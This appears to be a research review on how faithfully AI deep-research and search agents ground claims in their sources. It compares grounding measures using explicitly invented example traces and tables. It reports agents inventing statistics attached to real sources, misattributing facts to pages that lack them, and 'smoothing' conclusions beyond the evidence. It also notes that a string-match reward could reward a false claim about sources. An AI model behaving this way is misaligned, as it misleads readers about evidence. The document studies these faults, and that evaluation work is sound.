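For the three systems with enough visible reasoning, Zhan and colleagues linked each fault to the earlier faults it seemed to follow from. In the Gemini and OpenAI traces, more than 57% of the faults that started a chain occurred in the first third of the trace. The researchers recommend correcting errors early and making attention to long contexts more reliable. The first fault in a chain always comes before the others, so even unrelated faults linked in this way would tend to form chains that start early, though early correction probably still helps. The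 links are also based largely on one claim entailing another, which doesn't establish that the first caused the second. The low rates in the table's last column suggest that systems rarely plan new actions around an unsupported claim.

The claim checker agreed with human labels on 95.2% of claims from FEVER, a set based on Wikipedia, and on 87.3% of those from a set of scientific claims. Its instructions favour judging doubtful claims as supported, which would make the fabrication rates too low. Two people reviewed 20 full traces and found discrepancies in about 4% of units after three rounds of corrections to the prompts. They seem to have used the same traces for the corrections and the final review, so the error rate on new traces is probably higher.

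### Which component introduced the mistake

Many deep research systems consist of several models in sequence. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher combines the results into notes, and an orchestrator turns the notes into a report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested each component of three open systems by comparing the sentences it wrote with the material it received. The study used the pages saved in each system's log, which avoids problems with changed or blocked links.

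A sentence fails if the input doesn't support it, if it relies on uncited input, if it drops the citation, or if it keeps only some of the citations it needs. The table gives failure rates on 20 questions:

| Component | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher's summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter, which drafts chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
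| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The searchers in MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit summarize one page at a time, while AI-Q's summarizes several together. Combining sources therefore seems much riskier than condensing one. The systems also use different models. AI-Q uses GPT-5.2 as its orchestrator and the much smaller Nemotron Nano 30B as its researcher. MS-Agent uses GPT-5 and its smaller versions, and TrajectoryKit uses the small model gpt-oss-20b throughout.

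Citations supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed them in AI-Q's final reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's. About 95% of TrajectoryKit's faults were unsupported claims, often an invented statistic attached to a real source, while only about 11% of MS-Agent's faults were of this kind. Some MS-Agent reports cited the identification numbers of internal notes, which readers can't open. Readers can't check the claims in these reports, but the claims may still be correct.

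Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7% of the faults in AI-Q's reports to the orchestrator, although its researcher failed far more often. This is partly because the orchestrator doesn't use everything in the notes. The tracing method also works backwards from the report and stops at the first component that failed. If the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the fault only to the orchestrator.

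In one AI-Q trace, the search service introduced an unsupported claim that reached the report with citations. The service summarized articles about a new United States Space Force office for activity near the Moon, but added that the office would put tracking data into joint databases, which none of the articles mentioned. The researcher repeated the claim and attached the articles' addresses, and the orchestrator included it in the report with those links. Both of these components had reported their input accurately, so checking either one alone would not have revealed the error.

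Two simple changes to AI-Q seemed to increase the share of sentences with supporting citations, which was 64.5% on 50 questions. Giving the orchestrator extracts from the pages instead of the researcher's notes raised the share to 69.7%. Adding a sentence to the orchestrator's prompt telling it not to use uncited information raised it to 69.6%. The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so these gains could be partly due to chance.

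The automatic labels matched the final human labels on 38 of 50 sentences (kappa 0.62). This agreement is high enough to trust the large differences between components, but not differences of a few points.

### Claims that are smoother than their sources

A report can cite a relevant, supporting page for each claim and still mislead its reader. Singha Roy and colleagues call one such fault smoothing. A smoothed claim draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence, some of which support at least part of it, but the conclusion as a whole is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants.

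For example, a report by Claude Sonnet 5 concluded that reinforcement learning generalizes to new situations, while supervised fine-tuning tends to memorize its training data and struggles elsewhere. Some of the papers it cited support this, but others found that supervised fine-tuning can also generalize, sometimes better, and that the gains from reinforcement learning depend on the reward, the starting model and the amount of compute. A judge that looked only for a supporting page would have passed the claim despite the conflicting papers.

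To find such cases, Singha Roy and colleagues extract a report's main conclusions and search all its cited documents, once for evidence that supports each conclusion and once for evidence that limits or contradicts it. GPT-5 then scores each conclusion from 1 to 5. A 3 means the conclusion lacks an important qualification, a 4 means it seriously distorts the evidence, and a 5 means it is fundamentally misleading. The Sonnet 5 claim received a 4.

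The table gives results for the largest of the four question sets, which has 65 questions about AI research. The last column is the share of cited pages that the system opened.

| System | Score of 3 or more | Score of 4 or more | Cited pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| QUEST-35B-RL | 55.2% | 11.6% | 73.8% |
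| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| DR Tulu 8B | 61.3% | 7.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research (April 2026 preview) | 93.4% | 35.3% | Not visible |

The two systems known to be trained by reinforcement learning are in the middle, close to the Claude models. They are much smaller than frontier models and use different search tools, so the table can't isolate the effect of their training. DR Tulu's result shows that a citation reward doesn't necessarily prevent smoothing. Such a reward checks each claim against the text it cites, but the missing qualification may be in a document cited elsewhere in the report.

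The scores are better for ranking systems than for estimating how many claims are misleading. Two authors scored 73 claims and gave the same score to 58% of them. Of the claims that GPT-5 scored 3 or more, the first author gave 62% at least a 3, so over a third of the claims it flagged were doubtful by that standard. GPT-5's average scores for Luna and Gemini (1.71 and 3.04) were also further apart than the first author's (1.96 and 2.71). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the three systems they scored in the same order as GPT-5, but gave higher scores overall.

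The method can also assess a careful report unfairly, because it extracts each conclusion with only the qualifications in the same or neighbouring sentences. If the report discusses the exceptions in a later section, the judge doesn't receive them.

Singha Roy and colleagues suspect that systems smooth their claims partly because they don't read the pages they cite. Luna worked mostly from search extracts with a median length of 585 characters, which would often leave out a study's limitations. QUEST opened most of the pages it cited but received only extracts that another model chose as relevant to its search. The figures for the Claude models are harder to interpret because Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of it the models received.

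They tested the explanation by giving Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents they had cited. In some versions, they also told the models to state the conditions of each result, report disagreements and avoid conclusive language without clear evidence. This is the share of claims that scored 3 or more on 61 of the questions:

| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | 29.4% | 60.9% |
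| With instructions | 25.7% | 44.2% |
| With full documents | 23.4% | 50.7% |
| With both | 12.1% | 25.1% |

Providing full documents alone helped only modestly, so lack of reading can't be the whole explanation. Full documents and the instructions together more than halved the share of smoothed claims for both models. But the instructions closely match the judge's criteria, and a report could lower this share by hedging every conclusion. Singha Roy and colleagues print examples in which the main conclusions mostly remain and are better qualified, but they chose those examples by hand and didn't measure whether the new reports were as useful to readers.

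## The same traces scored by different measures

Studies of very similar agents report different rates of support, partly because their measures compare different parts of a trace. Two short invented traces show how much scores can differ between measures. In each, an agent is asked for the birth year of the director of "The Glass Harbour" and searches once. The film and its director are also invented, and the reference answer is 1931.

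| | Misattributed trace | Silent trace |
|---|---|---|
| First thought | I need the birth year of the film's director. | I need the birth year of the film's director. |
| First passage | "The Glass Harbour" is a 1968 film directed by Edvin Marsk. | "The Glass Harbour" is a 1968 film directed by Edvin Marsk (born 1931). |
| Second passage | The lighthouse at Torrey Point opened in 1931. | A passage about another film, with no mention of 1931. |
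| Second thought | The first document gives Edvin Marsk's birth year as 1931. | I can answer now. |
| Answer | 1931 | 1931 |

Suppose the agent in the misattributed trace remembered the year from training, while the agent in the silent trace didn't know it and took it from the first passage. A reader can confirm the silent agent's answer by opening that passage, but the other agent cites a passage that doesn't contain the year. A measure of support should therefore score the silent trace higher, but several don't.

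### Working out the scores

Exact match gives both traces a score of 1. Huang and colleagues, who developed SOAR, call this kind of tie "positive conflation". They use "negative ambiguity" for the corresponding problem with wrong answers, where a reward of zero doesn't show whether the agent lacked knowledge or misread a document.

Both traces pass the hit test, but the misattributed one passes only because of the lighthouse. If the software had cut off the second passage, the same answer would count as correct but unsupported. The accidental match could also distort training under Grounded Credit Assignment. If the agent had gone on to search for Marsk's biography, the one search likely to find real evidence, the method would treat that search as redundant because it came after the first hit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the first hit is only a proxy for useful searching.

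Zhou and colleagues check three links. Both traces pass the thought-to-query check. The thought-to-answer check ranks the traces in the wrong order, since the misattributed trace passes because its last thought contains "1931" and the silent one fails because its last thought doesn't. Both traces fail the information-to-thought check, the misattributed one for making an unsupported claim and the silent one for ignoring the passages, though a lenient judge might pass the misattributed trace.

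All four thoughts fail under the strict step label, so both traces have a reasoning quality index of 0. The prompt that Shao and colleagues gave their judge specifically requires explicit evidence for years, and the first passage has none for 1931. The silent agent fails because "I can answer now" makes no factual claim. The traces do differ in SeekBench's evidence state, because the silent agent had good evidence when it answered and the other agent didn't. The other agent would count as overconfident.

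Neither answer has a formal citation. If "the first document" counts as a citation, the misattributed trace fails a citation check because that document doesn't give the year. The silent trace also fails under MedAgent-R1's rule, which counts every uncited claim as fabricated. An audit that scored only existing citations would exclude the silent trace. The statement score from *Chaining the Evidence* is 0 for both traces because neither final answer names the director.

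SOAR's fabrication judge should rank the two agents correctly, since the year is missing from one agent's evidence and present in the other's. SOAR's source-match reward would not, because it relies on a string comparison. If the misattributing agent declared that its answer came from the search, the comparison would find "1931" in the lighthouse passage, and the agent would be rewarded for a false declaration.

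Both traces score 1 on the six-layer tree in the audit by Zhao and colleagues, because its judge receives the answer but not the thoughts. If each agent repeated its last thought in its answer, the silent trace would still score 1, but the misattributed trace would score 2, because the first layer accepts any on-topic citation.

Human annotators would do better, though perhaps not as much better as expected. Cheng and colleagues told theirs to choose "partly supported" when the evidence covers only some of the steps. The first passage names the director, so the misattributed answer could get that label. It would then not be counted in the 17.2% of Search-R1's answers that the annotators called unsupported. But they also told annotators to choose "unsupported" when the evidence doesn't contain enough information, so annotators could reasonably disagree about this trace. The silent trace is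 fully supported.

Deletion and replacement both separate the traces:

- **Deletion:** without the passages, the misattributing agent can copy 1931 from its own thought, or recall it again if the thoughts are missing too. The silent agent no longer has the year and will probably answer differently.
- **Replacement:** if 1931 becomes 1944 in the passages, the misattributing agent keeps its answer and the silent agent answers 1944. Without the lighthouse passage, the misattributed trace would presumably drop out of the test.

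These results are so clear only because the example fixes what each agent remembers.

### What each measure misses and costs

In the table, "misses" means faults that a measure does not detect, and "wrongly flags" means acceptable behaviour that it penalises. For deletion and replacement, an unchanged answer counts as a flag.

| Measure | What is compared | Misattributed | Silent | Misses | Wrongly flags | Cost to run |
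|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit test | Reference answer and retrieved text | Pass | Pass | Chance matches, false claims about a page | Yes/no and other inferred answers | String search, needs a reference answer |
| Thought to query | Query and the thought before it | Pass | Pass | Any misuse of documents | Sensible queries the thought doesn't explain | Entailment model or judge call per query |
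| Information to thought | Thought and the results before it | Fail | Fail | Misreadings, if the judge is lenient | Silent use of evidence | Judge call per search |
| Thought to answer | Answer and last thought | Pass | Fail | Invented evidence | Answers taken straight from a page | String search |
| Strict step label | Claims in a thought and retrieved text | Fail | Fail | Contradicting pages, faults only in the answer | Plans, accurate reports of missing evidence | Judge call per step |
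| Fabrication judge | Whole trace and retrieved facts | Fail | Pass | Some distortions of real pages | Honest use of memory | Judge call per trace |
| Citation check | Claim and the page it cites | Fail | Fail, if uncited claims count | Contradicting pages, citations added afterwards | Supported claims without citations | Judge call per claim |
| Six-layer tree | Answer, citations and all retrieved documents | 1 or 2 | 1 | Whether the evidence affected the answer | Answers from one authoritative source | Judge call per answer |
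| Human support label | Answer and retrieved evidence | Partial or none | Full | False statements in thoughts | Answers whose missing step is common knowledge | Several annotators per answer |
| Deletion | Answers with and without the passages | Unchanged | Changed | Answers that depend on a misread page | Facts also remembered or copied into thoughts | One new answer per trace |
| Replacement | Answers from original and altered passages | Unchanged | Changed | Changes caused by confusion | Justified distrust of an altered page | Edited passages and one new answer per trace |

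A test that is practical for a few thousand finished traces may be impractical during training. Cheng and colleagues calculate that running the deletion test on every rollout would require up to 16,000 extra answers every 25 training steps, one for each rollout. Their predictor needs at most 1,800 test answers over the same period, besides the traces used to fit it. Labelling steps for SeekBench also takes a lot of work, because an average trace in its main data set has about ten steps.

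### How the published findings fit together

In Shao and colleagues' study, the reasoning quality index was 0.08 for Search-R1 and 0.27 for the untrained model given worked examples. In Liu and colleagues' study, the average grounded share barely changed (75.0% to 76.9%), although it fell on MuSiQue and Bamboogle. An agent that keeps using its documents but stops describing them could produce both results.

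Suppose an agent gives 100 correct answers, each with one thought before its only search and one after:

| Invented example | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the retrieved fact accurately | 54 | 16 |
| Uses the retrieved fact silently | 21 | 61 |
| Answers from memory, with no hit | 25 | 23 |
| **Grounded share** | **75%** | **77%** |
| **Reasoning quality index** | **0.27** | **0.08** |

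Only accurate reports count towards the index. Each adds one grounded thought out of two, so 54 of them give 0.27 and 16 give 0.08. These invented scores match the published ones almost exactly, even though the documents support slightly more answers after training. The two findings are therefore compatible, but this example doesn't show that silence is the actual cause.

Something similar may have happened in Liu and colleagues' own agent. At several stages of Search-R1 training, they sampled five attempts at each of 700 questions. Their logs show that, for correct answers with a hit, the final turns contained 158,538 tokens in total before training and 125,836 at step 900, though the total rose and fell in between. The number of such answers probably at least doubled, since average exact match rose from 14.0% to 37.4% over training. If so, the average final turn shrank by more than half.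 Some of the lost text may have been padding, but shorter final turns left the trained agent less room to discuss its evidence.

The falls on MuSiQue and Bamboogle can't be explained by the agent leaving its thoughts unwritten, because the hit test doesn't use thoughts. On those two benchmarks, the agent retrieved the answer string for fewer questions and gave more correct answers without retrieving it. SeekBench would probably miss much of this change, because its filters remove questions the agent could have answered without searching, like the one in the misattributed trace.

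The small rise in the average grounded share disappeared when Liu and colleagues trained Search-R1 again with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. They did this to check that the penalty setting didn't explain the gains from their own method. The average share was 74.4%, slightly below the untrained model's 75.0%. The two runs therefore don't reliably show whether outcome reward raises or lowers the average share for the small model.

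Zhou and colleagues scored only trained agents on the three links, so their results neither confirm nor contradict a decline. Their scores still look inconsistent with SeekBench's. They accepted 56.4% of Search-R1's thoughts about search results on HotpotQA, while Shao and colleagues found only 10–14% of its thoughts grounded when the agent had partial or good evidence. The two studies used different benchmarks, different standards and possibly different model versions. If an agent accurately reported that a passage lacked the director's birth year, Zhou and colleagues' information-to-thought judge should accept the thought, but it would probably not count as grounded under SeekBench's strict step label.

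The name "Search-R1" also covers agents trained with different rewards. Liu and colleagues reward correct format as well as exact match, while Cheng and colleagues add a bonus for answering correctly without a search. These differences can matter, since a format reward coincided with a sharp drop in Search-R1's information-to-thought score. Some of the disagreement between studies may therefore come from differences between the agents they tested.

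In the human audit, Search-R1 had slightly fewer unsupported answers than the untrained agent. This result fits better with trained agents writing less about their sources than with a general loss of support, because the annotators judged only the answers and did not penalize an agent for writing little about its sources. MedAgent-R1's fabrication rate may have risen after outcome training for a similar reason, since an agent that writes less about its sources will probably also leave out more citations.

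### Which measures to combine

To find out whether readers can check an agent's answers, a developer could start with the hit test and send only the hits to a judge or a person. Hits need this second check, as the lighthouse example shows. When the answer is an ordinary name or date, a miss is good evidence that no passage states it, because the test rarely fails to find such an answer when it is there. Yes/no questions should go straight to the judge. If the product shows citations, the judge should also compare each claim with the page it cites.

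The information-to-thought check is too coarse to measure whether an agent describes its documents truthfully, because that depends on the agent's individual claims. A judge should label each claim as supported, contradicted or absent from the documents, and count thoughts without claims separately. This would distinguish the misattributed trace, which makes a false claim about a source, from the silent trace, which makes none. People should label a sample of the same claims, because a judge's errors can be as large as the differences between agents.

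To find out whether training caused a change, a developer needs to compare the same model before and after training, with the same prompt and questions. Labeling the answers for support, and the claims separately, would distinguish an agent that no longer has evidence for its answers from one that has stopped discussing that evidence. The developer should report the grounded share alongside the share of all questions with a supported correct answer, because the first can fall while the second rises.

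Replacement is the best available test of whether a correction on a web page would reach the user, provided someone reads the changed answers to rule out confusion. Asking the question without a search engine, and deleting both the passages and the thoughts from the finished trace, are better tests of whether the search was needed at all. The result of asking without a search engine still depends on how answers are scored. Without searching, Cheng and colleagues' untrained 3-billion-parameter model answered 14.2% of NQ questions correctly by exact match, and 21.1% when the reference answer could appear anywhere in its response.

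The hit test or a small trained judge may be the only practical choice for a training reward. The evaluation should then use a measure that wasn't part of the reward, preferably human labels of whether the retrieved documents support each answer, with all the agents answering the same questions.
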